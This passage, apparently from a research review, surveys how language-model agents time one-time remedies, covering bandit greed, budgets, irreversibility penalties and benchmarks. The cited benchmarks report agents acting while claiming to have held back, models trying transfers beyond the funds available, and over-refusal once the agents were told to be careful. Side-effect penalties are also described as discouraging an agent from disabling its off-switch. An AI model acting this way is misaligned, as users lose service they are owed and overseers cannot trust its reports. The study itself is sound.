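The best-known result on greedy language models concerns a different mistake, which is settling early on the best option found so far. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports this tendency in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. After 50 choices among 10 options, the 2-billion-parameter model had tried 40% of them, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models had tried 65%. With 20 options, the larger models tried only 45%.

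In a bandit problem, choosing an option doesn't use it up. The models went wrong by learning too little about the alternatives, so this result is poor evidence that language models use remedies too early. If the same habit carried over to one-time remedies, an agent would be more likely to ignore a remedy it had never used, and so to hoard it.

The fixes for too little exploration don't carry over well to one-time remedies either. The largest model nearly matched a standard bandit algorithm when it tried every option at the start, but an agent can't try a last appeal just to see how it works. Schmied and colleagues also trained a model with a bonus for choosing untried options, which raised the share of options it explored from 50% to 70%, but with a one-time remedy, such a bonus would reward the agent for using it up.

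In another experiment from the same paper, the 27-billion-parameter model had to write out the standard algorithm, do its calculations and act on the result. The calculations were right 87% of the time. In those cases, the model still chose the best option it had already tried (58%) more often than the option it had calculated to be best (21%). An agent could similarly calculate a threshold correctly and then fail to act on it.

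*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model had to get through a simple maze by collecting a key and opening a locked door, and its instructions always stated whether it had the key. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs about the maze from its internal activations and its goals from its choices. They measured how far each move fell short of the best one, given those beliefs and goals. Over 3,194 decisions, the average shortfall was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first.

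The size of this gap is uncertain because the estimated goals predicted only 29% of the model's moves in new situations before reasoning and 45% after, while guessing among the four directions would get 25%. But in three cases in the study, the model correctly reported that a wall was in the way and walked into it. An agent needs to be told that it has one refund left, but telling it may not be enough to make it take that into account.

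### How far ahead models plan

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that language models which reason step by step in effect follow a myopic rule, because they choose whatever looks best at each step. They prove that the loss from such a rule can be arbitrarily large. For example, an agent following it would use a remedy to gain 1 today even if the same remedy would gain a million next week. They also prove that looking one step ahead is enough to find the best policy in some environments. But it would not help an agent save a remedy for a need twenty steps away, unless the agent also had a good estimate of the value of still holding the remedy.

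In experiments, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions by following links through a database of facts. Some first links looked promising but led away from the answer. The model often took them when it scored one step at a time. Keeping several candidate paths helped only a little, while simulating later steps before choosing helped much more. All the methods did about equally well after a forced correct first step, and all of them failed after a forced bad one.

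This shows how much an early mistake can matter, but the step-by-step agent was designed to choose by immediate scores. Llama 3.1 8B is too small and old to show whether a model that reasons at length does the same.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studied newer models without building in a rule for them. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three games of one to five rounds, including one in which players drew on a shared stock that could collapse if they took too much. The researchers predicted the models' choices in new scenarios better when they allowed for imperfect decisions than when they assumed that the models planned perfectly to the end of the game.

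Those imperfections included looking only one step ahead, discounting, random lapses and a habit of repeating the last action, so the better predictions don't show that short-sightedness was the main problem. In the final round, with no future to plan for, the models still behaved more selfishly than their answers to separate preference tests implied. An agent can likewise use a remedy at the wrong time because it favors the wrong outcomes, and planning further ahead would not correct that.

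### Limited tool calls

Budgets for searches and calculations are closer to one-time remedies, because each use leaves less for later. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models and GPT-5.5 in *To Call or Not to Call*. They had each model answer every question with and without a tool, so they could calculate how much each use of the tool helped or hurt.

On 500 requests to describe people, places and other things, the models made opposite mistakes with web search. Mistral 3.1 24B never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. Llama 3.2 3B always searched, even when that made its answer worse. GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the requests and scored 0.85, the same as without searching. It would have scored 0.94 if the better of its answers with and without search had been picked in hindsight for each request. Some of that difference is probably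 luck, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run and picking in hindsight always selects the better one.

With a limit of *K* searches, a model would ideally use them on the *K* requests where they gain most. Wu and colleagues compared this ideal with the first *K* searches that each model chose to make, and found that models were poor at picking the most valuable ones. But a holder can't expect to match a choice made in hindsight. In the six-roll example, someone who could see every roll in advance would gain 5.56 on average, slightly more than the 5.27 from the best policy, and that difference comes from knowing the future rolls rather than from better timing with the same information.

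The researchers improved some models' choices about when to search by training a small program to predict, from a model's internal activations, which questions the model couldn't answer alone. With searches limited to 40% of requests, this raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 0.67 to 0.71. With a 20% limit, it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.68 to 0.66. The method ranks all the questions before using any searches, so it would need a threshold for deciding when to search if the agent didn't know its future problems.

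### Six problems on one budget

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with a single budget for each set. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the model used without a limit. It covered reasoning text in one version and tool actions in the other. The paper also tested each model on the problems separately, then calculated how the model could best have divided its budget. In 72 comparisons covering six models, the best division would have scored higher than the model did 71 times and the same once.

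Some of the losses resemble premature use. With the tighter budget and no tools, the first problem took up between 21% and 53% of the text that the researchers could assign to a problem. An equal share would have been 17%, and the problems were in random order. Under both budgets, every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first.

When agents had tools, their main mistake often changed with the budget, so a single label such as "greedy" would not describe it. Among the problems that GPT-5.5 missed but the best division of its budget would have covered, 66% of the misses under the tighter budget happened because it had spent the budget elsewhere. Under the looser budget, 55% happened because it stopped after making partial progress. Stopping early resembles hoarding, since unspent actions were worth nothing after the test.

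These tests were easier than timing a one-time remedy. The models could see all six problems at the start and spend a little on each before deciding where to spend more, while the holder of a remedy usually doesn't know next year's problems and can't use a tenth of an appeal. But part of the gap between the models' results and the best division of the budget was unavoidable, because that division relied on knowing which problems the model could solve. Splitting the budget equally beat at least three of the six models under the looser budget without tools, but that comparison also favored the equal split, because it counted a problem as solved if any recorded attempt had succeeded within the problem's share.

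Making a model look briefly at every problem before returning to any of them had mixed results. Under the tighter budget, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 problems but lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics score from 4.48 to 4.04. The researchers suggest that this approach helps most when early feedback, such as a failed software test, shows where more work would be useful.

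### What has changed with newer models

The models in *R³-Bench* are far stronger than Gemma 2. With tools and the looser budget, Claude Opus 4.8 came within 3% to 11% of the best division in all three subjects. But performance can fall sharply when the budget is tight. In abstract reasoning with tools, GPT-5.5 solved 4.72 of an achievable 5.24 problems under the looser budget, but only 1.80 of 4.92 under the tighter one.

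General ability was also a poor predictor of how well a model would divide its budget. Wang, Ma and colleagues compared the models on an index that combines more than fifty benchmarks, and found that pairs with similar scores differed about as much in their budget losses as pairs with very different scores. Six models are too few to rule out a connection, but a developer can't assume that a more capable model will time a remedy better.

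GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 did well when Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues limited the number of questions they could ask, which suggests that some newer models are better at choosing worthwhile uses. Those tests are also closer to one-time remedies, because an agent can't ask part of a question. But the agents only had to ration questions within one task, not save one for a need that might arise months later.

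## Penalising the loss of options in training

Developers can try to prevent premature use of a one-time remedy by adding an irreversibility penalty, which lowers an agent's reward when its action puts states or goals out of reach. This gives even an agent that never looks ahead a reason to save the remedy.

Researchers designed these penalties to prevent side effects. A robot that earns a reward for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase, and its developers can't list everything it should leave intact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the common form:

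reward = r − β × d.

Here r is the reward for the task, and d is how much worse the agent's options are than in a baseline, the situation it would otherwise be in. The developer chooses the weight, β, which should be large enough that the agent won't break a vase to save a few steps, but small enough that it will still break eggs to make an omelette. For a one-time remedy, β × d should equal the saving value.

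### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the situation at the start, but it can lead an agent to prevent changes that would happen without it. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state where it is intact, so some agents with this baseline took it off the belt. An agent managing a bank account might similarly stop the customer from claiming the year's only fee refund herself.

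Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere, but it can lead an agent to undo its own good work. In a second gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counted as a change and was penalised at every step. Several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

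The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalised for each change only once. To include delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt, the agent has to simulate what would follow from acting and from doing nothing.

### Relative reachability

Let R(s, x) be how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, γⁿ if the quickest route takes n steps, and 0 if there is no route. If the agent is in state s, the baseline state is s′ and there are N possible states, relative reachability is

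d = (1/N) Σₓ max[R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0].

This is the average loss of reachability across all states, ignoring any gains.

A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, so breaking one vase incurs the same penalty as breaking a hundred. In a gridworld where a box blocked the way, this measure failed with every baseline. Any push made the exact starting position unreachable and incurred the same penalty, so the agent took the shortest route and jammed the box in a corner. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route and pushed the box somewhere it could still be moved. When relative reachability was combined with the stepwise baseline, the agent also left the sushi alone and kept the vase off the belt.

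None of these gridworlds included a one-time remedy, but the formula can be applied to one. Suppose the agent can move freely between all ordinary situations, and the only permanent fact is whether the remedy is still available. With γ set to 1, using the remedy puts half of all states out of reach, so d is 0.5 whether the remedy is a $5 refund or a last appeal. If the agent starts with two copies, each use puts a third of all states out of reach, although the last copy is usually harder to give up.

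Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps based on human feedback. With enough weight on the states where a remedy is available, the penalty could match the value of saving the remedy, but somebody would have to work out that value first.

The stepwise baseline handles some deadlines well. If a remedy expires tonight, it will be gone tomorrow whether or not the agent uses it, so using it loses no options and incurs no penalty. But if a student has one essay left and a free extension that never expires, using the extension would still incur the full penalty, even though she has nothing to save it for.

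### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure options by goals instead of states. The developer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, and the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most it could achieve on goal i after taking action a. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent's reward is then

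r − λ × penalty / scale,

where λ is the weight and the scale is Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), the total the agent could achieve on these goals after doing nothing now. This is a stepwise inaction baseline.

Turner and colleagues tested an agent in five gridworlds. It had to avoid jamming a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt and stopping a moving pallet. A version of the agent that simulated the effects of its actions passed all five. Relative reachability, which they ran with the older inaction baseline, failed on the off-switch and the vase. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Apparently, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals often also preserves its ability to pursue goals people care about.

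Random goals are less likely to protect a particular remedy. Suppose there are 30 goals, each worth 1 if the agent does nothing, and using the remedy halves the value of three of them. The penalty is 1.5 and the scale is 30, so the penalty divided by the scale is 0.05. With the paper's default weight of 0.67, the agent would use the remedy for any gain worth more than about 3% of the reward for finishing its task.

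A developer could instead set a single auxiliary goal, meeting the holder's later needs. Using the remedy might then destroy all of that goal's value, but dividing by the scale turns any total loss into 1. The agent would lose 0.67 whether saving the remedy was worth 3.4 or 3,400, so the developer would need a different scale.

This penalty also counts increases in what the agent can achieve. Turner and colleagues included them because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps its options, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. But a Chapter 7 discharge can make it easier for a debtor to save, move house or change jobs. An agent with these as auxiliary goals would incur a penalty for the benefits that justify using the remedy.

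### Rewarding future tasks

Side effects matter partly because people will want other things done later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turn this idea into a bonus for staying able to do them:

bonus = β × D × Σᵢ F(i)Vᵢ.

F(i) is the chance that task i comes next. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. If task i would take nᵢ steps from the agent's state and nᵢ′ steps from the baseline state, Vᵢ is γ raised to the larger of the two. The agent therefore gets no extra credit for keeping a task possible when it would otherwise have become impossible. In a deterministic environment, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

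In the experiments, an exact version of the future-task bonus left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in the three other gridworlds where it could run. A reward for reversibility did much worse in a puzzle where the agent had to collect two coins without trapping two boxes. Collecting a coin was irreversible, so the agent lost this reward whether or not it trapped the boxes, and it trapped both, as did an agent with no extra reward. An approximate version of the future-task bonus averaged 0.53 side effects per episode in that puzzle. In a three-box puzzle too large for the exact version, it averaged 1.04, compared with 3 for the agent with no extra reward.

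The baseline here is a default policy, such as doing nothing, that runs from the start of the task. Krakovna and colleagues chose it over the stepwise baseline because of cases like the following. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and it gains nothing by closing the door afterwards because a broken vase is now the default. Likewise, if a bank let customers cancel a refund claim within a day and keep their right to claim, an agent trained with the stepwise baseline would have no incentive to cancel a mistaken claim.

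In principle, this bonus is the best suited of the three to one-time remedies. If F matched the holder's real later needs and each task were weighted by its stakes, the bonus the agent lost by using the remedy could equal the saving value. But the published version treats every possible end state as an equally likely task worth 1. If 10 of 1,000 end states require the remedy, the agent loses at most 1% of the bonus by using it, even if the holder will need the remedy for 30% of their real problems.

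An agent that expects goals to change won't necessarily avoid irreversible actions. Mayer (2024), in *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, studied robots that helped a person in worlds with two or four locations. When the person acted randomly or only approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often.

### A penalty of exactly the right size

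The open-ended die example shows why even a well-chosen penalty can fail. When the discount factor and persistence are both 0.9, a remedy that never survives use is worth 4.20 and saving it is worth 3.40, so the holder should use it on a roll of 4 or higher.

Without a penalty, a myopic agent uses the remedy on any roll. With a fixed penalty of 3.4, using it on a 4 earns 0.6 and using it on a 3 earns −0.4, so the agent chooses correctly while rolls keep coming. On the last roll, however, saving the remedy is worth nothing, so the agent should use it whatever the number. The penalty still stops it from using the remedy on a 1, 2 or 3, which reduces the average gain from that roll from 3.50 to 2.50.

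An agent that plans ahead already counts the later uses it would give up, so adding the penalty counts them twice. The harm depends on when the developer adds the penalty. An agent trained with the penalty expects it to apply to later uses too, which makes waiting less attractive. Waiting is then worth 1.23, and the agent needs a roll of at least 3.40 + 1.23 = 4.63. It therefore waits for at least a 5, and the remedy gains the holder 3.99 on average instead of 4.20. If the developer instead subtracts the penalty from the scores of an already trained agent, the agent needs at least 3.40 + 3.40 = 6.80. That is higher than any roll, so the agent never uses the remedy while occasions continue.

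Developers can avoid counting the loss twice by penalising waiting as well. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, mention a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues on potential-based shaping, a type of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The developer assigns each state a number, called its potential. At each step, the agent's extra reward is the discount factor times the new state's potential, minus the old state's potential.

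Suppose the potential is 4.20 with the remedy and 0 without it. The penalty for using the remedy is 4.20. The average penalty for waiting is 4.20 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 4.20 = 0.80, so the difference is again 3.40 and a myopic agent waits for a 4. On the last roll, the penalty for letting the remedy expire is also 4.20, so the agent uses it whatever the roll. For an agent that plans ahead, the discounted penalties add up to an average of 4.20 whatever it does, so they don't affect its choice.

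| Agent | Uses the remedy while occasions continue | Uses it on the last roll |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | On 4 or more | On anything |
| Myopic, no penalty | On anything | On anything |
| Myopic, fixed penalty | On 4 or more | On 4 or more |
| Plans ahead, fixed penalty in training | On 5 or more | On 4 or more |
| Plans ahead, fixed penalty added afterwards | Never | On 4 or more |
| Either kind, with the potential | On 4 or more | On anything |

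A developer still has to estimate the 4.20 to guide a myopic agent. For an agent that plans well, a poor estimate does no harm, although it may not speed up learning.

### Choosing the weight

On this die, a myopic agent behaves correctly with any fixed penalty above 3 and up to 4, as long as more occasions are coming. But the right range depends on the circumstances. If persistence falls to 0.5, saving the remedy is worth 1.62, and a penalty of 3.4 wrongly stops the agent from using it on a 2 or 3. On the skewed die, with faces worth up to 32, saving the remedy is worth 14.1, and the same penalty wrongly lets the agent use it on a 4.

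The methods researchers used to choose weights in gridworlds would not work well here. The 2018 study of relative reachability tried eight weights and kept the one that scored highest on a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted. A developer with such a measure for one-time remedies could train the agent on it directly.

The 2020 study of future tasks used the largest weight that still let the agent complete its current task. Suppose the task is to resolve a complaint about a $5 fee, and only the bank's yearly refund would resolve it. The developer would then have to lower the weight until the agent used the refund, even though using it on so small a fee is premature.

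Too large a weight on the penalty can keep an agent from doing anything useful. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, agents with a weight λ above 1 never reached the goal. Reaching it ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, which incurred the maximum penalty and left the agent a net reward of 1 − λ. An emergency stop that shut down the agent along with the plant would incur the same penalty.

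In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight of a similar penalty while a language agent works, raising it after bad outcomes and lowering it after good ones. That feedback may come too late for a one-time remedy, because the harm from using the remedy too early may not appear for months.

### No penalty for doing nothing

Turner and colleagues designed their baseline so that an agent never incurs a penalty for doing nothing. An agent can therefore let the 12-month limit on a pension withdrawal pass without being penalised, though the reward for its task may still give it a reason to act.

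When doing nothing would be disastrous, this baseline can also make an agent careless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car that will crash on a winding road if the driver does nothing. An agent driving the car wouldn't incur a penalty for spilling coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Likewise, if an agent would lose two remedies by doing nothing in an emergency, it could use both without penalty even if one would be enough.

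### Learning which actions are irreversible

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021), by Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues, describes a way to detect irreversible actions without the set of states, goals or tasks that the earlier measures need. The agent takes pairs of events from its own experience and learns to predict which came first. If two events always happen in the same order, the agent probably did something irreversible between them. One version penalises actions that look irreversible, and another blocks them. In simple tests, such as balancing a pole on a cart, blocking can prevent failure even if the agent has no access to the task's reward.

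"Refund available" always comes before "refund used", so an agent should learn that claiming the refund is irreversible. With the blocking version, the agent will never claim it. The penalty version allows a claim when enough is at stake, but the order of events doesn't show how much the refund is worth. Even waiting looks irreversible if the agent can see the date, because 2 March never comes after 3 March of the same year.

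*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises this method for judging reversibility over a fixed, short period and using one threshold for every situation. Its alternative penalty is a weight times (1 − Φ), where Φ is a running estimate of how reversible the action is within a chosen number of steps. The choice of period matters for a remedy like Breathing Space, which comes back after 12 months. Using it looks permanent over one month but can look fully reversible over 13, even though the debtor has gone a year without protection. The alternative also returns the agent to an earlier state after some mistakes, which is easy in a simulation, but a court won't restore an appeal that has been used.

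### Penalties for language agents

Recent work on language agents has mostly discouraged particular actions instead of measuring lost options. Li and Shi trained a small Qwen model to do tasks by typing computer commands, with a penalty for destructive ones such as deleting a database. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The model completed about 10% of tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. It issued about 13 productive commands per episode with the penalty, compared with 4 without it, so the penalty didn't make it passive. But success was too rare to show whether the penalty would hold back a capable agent.

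When Li and Shi used a penalty with no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run. They call this the inaction trap, because the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to do nothing. They recommend keeping the task reward, pairing the penalty with a reward for the correct action, and starting training with some demonstrations of that action.

Their recommendation to penalise only what an agent does, never what it fails to do, also fits one-time remedies badly, because an agent that lets a valuable remedy expire has failed to act. Their penalties target behaviour that doesn't determine whether the task succeeds, such as phoning outside business hours, whereas using the remedy may be the only way to succeed. A developer could penalise use below the threshold and reward use above it, but would have to calculate the threshold for each training example.

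Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, found that small models learned more from good examples than from bad ones. They built simulated office tools and labelled each by its effect, from harmless calculations to destructive actions that need the user's confirmation. Training on good examples raised a Qwen model's task success from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop it had not seen. Further training against bad actions brought no further improvement.

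The models' caution carried over to new tools less well than their efficiency did. They tended to associate asking for confirmation with particular tool names, and showing them the labels helped only a little. An agent that has learned to protect a bank's yearly refund may therefore fail to protect a hotel's one free cancellation.

Training can also make a model too reluctant to act. Public training data that included refusals cut the Qwen model's score on one part of a standard tool-use test from 88.0 to 31.4, although its results on Kovalenko and Redchych's own tasks looked perfect. Filtering out the refusals restored the score to 84.8. A developer who teaches an agent to save remedies by showing it many refusals could similarly make it too reluctant to use them, and not notice.

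Blocking actions after training has the same risk. When Kang and colleagues added the POLAR safeguard to gpt-oss-120B, the model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

### Putting the remedy in the state

Developers can instead leave the reward unchanged and let the agent learn the value of saving a remedy. The agent's state must record whether the remedy is available, and episodes must be long enough to include later occasions to use it. For a bank's yearly refund, an episode could be a simulated year, with a reward for each dollar the customer recovers. The state would include the number of refunds left and the number of days until the right to a refund renews.

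Suppose saving the refund is worth $25 in June. A fixed $25 penalty for using it would be about right for a myopic agent in June, but would wrongly block a $20 refund on 31 December. An agent trained on whole years without a penalty can learn to lower its threshold for using the refund in December, and it doesn't count the loss twice. SpireZero, a game-playing agent, learned to value its potions without any penalty for using them.

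This approach needs more training and a realistic simulation of later problems, including the rare emergencies that training tends to miss. If a serious emergency occurs in one year in 1,000, the developer can include one in every tenth simulated year and give those years one-hundredth of their normal weight in training. The agent then sees enough emergencies without learning that they are common. For a remedy that nobody thought to simulate, a rough penalty may still be better than nothing, because it gives the agent some reason not to use the remedy on a trivial problem.

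*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) examines planning with learned models of the world that are trained to minimise squared error and therefore predict the average of the possible futures. If a robot might either fall or stay on its feet, the average shows no fall, so the planner does not account for the danger.

The same error would make an agent undervalue a one-time remedy. An agent that expects every later die roll to be the average, 3.5, values saving at 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.5 = 2.84. It would use the remedy on a 3 because it ignores the possibility of waiting for a 5 or 6. The paper's planner samples several futures for each plan instead of averaging them. An agent that considered each possible roll separately, and chose what to do after seeing it, would correctly value saving at 3.40 and wait for a 4.

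## Testing whether a model saves and uses remedies well

Most benchmarks score an agent only on its current task, so their scores can't show that it used a remedy too early. Two benchmarks from 2026 test abilities closer to those needed to time a remedy. One tests whether a model notices that an action removes an option, and the other tests whether it refrains from acting when acting would be wrong.

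### Records that are better left unread

In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) gave models 60 short stories in which they could travel back in time once and change something, usually a single fact. Before leaving, a model could read records of the past, one at a time. Under one rule, reading only gave the model information. Under the other, whatever it had read stayed true, so reading a record could make the change it needed impossible. The prompts were identical except for the rule.

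In one story, a dance goes ahead only if a golden dragon head was put on the troupe's van and the troupe gathers at the right gate. There is a 30% chance that the head was on the van, and the model can go back and load it. A city notice names the gate, so the model should read it under either rule. A photo taken after the van left shows whether the head was left behind. Under the second rule, a model can succeed every time by loading the head without looking at the photo. If it looks first, there is a 70% chance it will see that the head was left behind, and it can then no longer load it. Its overall chance of success is therefore only 30%.

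The stories are small enough for a program to calculate the chance of success after every possible action. Zhang scored each action by its regret, which is how far its expected value falls below that of the best available action. Looking at the photo has a regret of 0.7, even if the model is lucky and the head turns out to be on the van.

A model could avoid harmful records just by reading less, so only 30 of the 60 stories are built around one. In another 15, the model has to read a particular record, and reading it removes no change the model needs. In the last 15, reading a record removes a possible change, but the information is worth more than that change. A model that never read anything would succeed about half the time in these last two groups, while the best policy would succeed more than 90% of the time.

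Zhang ran five models for a total of 20,520 episodes. The table shows the results under the second rule. The last column comes from the 15 stories with a necessary record, and the other columns come from the 30 stories with a harmful record.

| Model | Read the harmful record | Succeeded | Read it despite one reminder in the rule | Read it despite a reminder on every record | Read the necessary record |
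|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% | 14% | 3% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% | 27% | 6% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% | 27% | 1% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% | 71% | 70% | 83% |
| Best policy | 0% | 91% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When reading was harmless, the first four models succeeded 94% of the time, the same as the best policy. Their losses therefore came from the second rule, not from the difficulty of the stories. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, succeeded only 73% of the time even when reading was harmless, partly because it often failed to give a valid answer.

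Haiku and Luna seem to have understood the rule. After reading a record that blocked a change they needed, Haiku tried to make the change anyway only 5% of the time, and Luna 2%. Sonnet tried 39% of the time, but almost always wrote that the change would fail. However, these models failed to apply the rule before reading. In one story, Haiku worked out that acting immediately would succeed 60% of the time and that an unwelcome photo would ruin the task. It then looked at the photo, which cut its chance of success to 30%, without comparing the two figures.

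Sonnet is a larger model than Haiku but read harmful records twice as often. It read records more often when they were harmful (56%) than when they were not (41%). Sonnet's higher effort setting doesn't explain the difference between the models, since Haiku at the same setting read harmful records 24% of the time. Sonnet wrote less than half as much as Haiku before acting. Longer reasoning might have helped Sonnet, but Zhang did not control for length.

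The reminder was a single sentence stating that reading a record can make some changes impossible. It removed between a third and a half of the harmful reads by Haiku, Luna and Sonnet when it appeared once in the rule, and nearly all of them when it was attached to every record. Attaching it to every record worked as well as adding notes that named exactly what each record would lock. These models could work out the consequences themselves, but did so reliably only when reminded as they chose whether to read a record.

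This gives some support for putting the warning about a one-time remedy in the description of the tool that uses it, as well as in the agent's general instructions. However, Zhang did not test tools, and Kovalenko and Redchych found that labelling office tools by their effects helped small models only a little. Zhang also did not try the repeated reminder in the stories where reading removes an option but is still worthwhile, and the reminder might make models too cautious there.

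The percentages depend on how the rule is worded. When Zhang paraphrased it, harmful reads rose from 56% to 77% for Sonnet and fell from 39% to 25% for Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the stories, and fresh copies of it checked them. The copies' 420 trial solutions all agreed with the solver, but Zhang has not yet had people validate the stories. The time-travel rule also states the danger openly, which a bank's terms and conditions may not.

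### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

Each of Zhang's models had to avoid losing an option by accident. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can refrain from an action they were asked to take. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software systems. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing address, a broken tool or a contradictory record, so the agent should refuse or ask a question.

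An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that ignores the detail and acts at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

Liu and colleagues checked both what agents did and what they wrote. They used a log of tool calls to check whether the agent had taken the critical action, and GPT-5.4 to judge whether its final reply declined the request. (Half of the tasks asked only for a report, so those were decided by the GPT-5.4 judgment alone.) When agents should have held back, they did so and told the user 59.9% of the time. In 17.8% of cases they took no action but gave no clear refusal or question, in 19.7% they went ahead, and in the remaining 2.6% they went ahead but claimed to have held back. Checking only the reply would pass an agent that used a customer's only refund and then told her it was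 saving the refund for later.

The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%. On average, models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they shouldn't. All of these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so today's best would probably score higher. But newer models were not always better at holding back. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly held back 43% of the time, compared with 52% for the older V3.2.

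Two of the findings are worrying for one-time remedies. Agents were no more likely to decline when a task would change something (63%) than when it only asked for a report (62%). When the problem became visible only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen it, so having the information was not enough to prevent them, as with Haiku and the photo.

A test also has to record what an agent attempts. Three models tried to send $5 million from an account that held $4,825, and only the lack of money stopped them. Anyone who checked just the final balance would have counted all three as safe.

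Liu and colleagues also tried telling agents to check each request carefully and not to proceed if anything was wrong. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 40.1% to 62.9% but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 59.1% to 51.2%, because Opus began refusing tasks it should have done. A developer therefore has to know whether a model proceeds too readily or refuses too often before telling it to be more careful.

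Neither benchmark tests whether a model chooses the right time to use a remedy. Zhang's stories end after one trip, so the model has no reason to save an option for later. In the other benchmark, the forbidden action is wrong whatever happens later, whereas using a remedy too early may cause no harm until the remedy is needed again.

### A test built from six die rolls

The six-roll example can fill this gap, because backward induction gives the right choice for every roll. The obvious way to score a model is by its average gain, but very different policies can have the same average:

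| Policy | Average gain | Regret from premature use | Regret from hoarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 5.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the remedy at once | 3.50 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Always wait for the last roll | 3.50 | 0 | 1.77 |
| Toss a coin at every roll | 3.45 | 1.57 | 0.26 |
| Use it only on a 6 | 3.99 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Use it on a 5 or 6, then on anything at the last roll | 5.24 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Using the remedy at once and always waiting for the last roll both average 3.50 and have a total regret of 1.77, so a tester can't tell premature use from hoarding by either measure. The tester has to add up the regret from each kind of mistake separately.

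The regret of a mistaken choice is the difference between its value and the value of the alternative. On the first roll, saving the remedy is worth 5.13, so using it on a 3 has a regret of 2.13 and using it on a 5 has a regret of only 0.13. Declining a 6 has a regret of 0.87. A test that only counted right and wrong answers would treat the first two mistakes as equal, although one is 16 times as large as the other.

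Whole games test some situations rarely or not at all. If a model uses its remedy on the first roll, the game doesn't show what it would have done on the fifth, and even the best policy reaches the last roll with the remedy unused in only about one game in eight. A better test puts the model directly into each of the 36 possible situations, from a 1 on the first roll to a 6 on the last, with the remedy still available. The model should use it in 16 of them and save it in 20. Testers still need some whole games to check that the model keeps track of whether it has used the remedy.

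The answers also show the model's threshold on each roll, which should be 6, 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 in turn. A model that always waits for a 4 uses the remedy too readily at the start and saves it too long at the end, and its answers would clearly show the same threshold on every roll.

Liu and colleagues used a standard method for separating a model's ability to tell two kinds of situation apart from its general leaning towards action. For the die test, let H be the share of the 20 "save" situations in which the model saves the remedy, and F the share of the 16 "use" situations in which it wrongly does the same. Then

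ability = z(H) − z(F)

leaning = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A positive leaning means the model is too ready to act.

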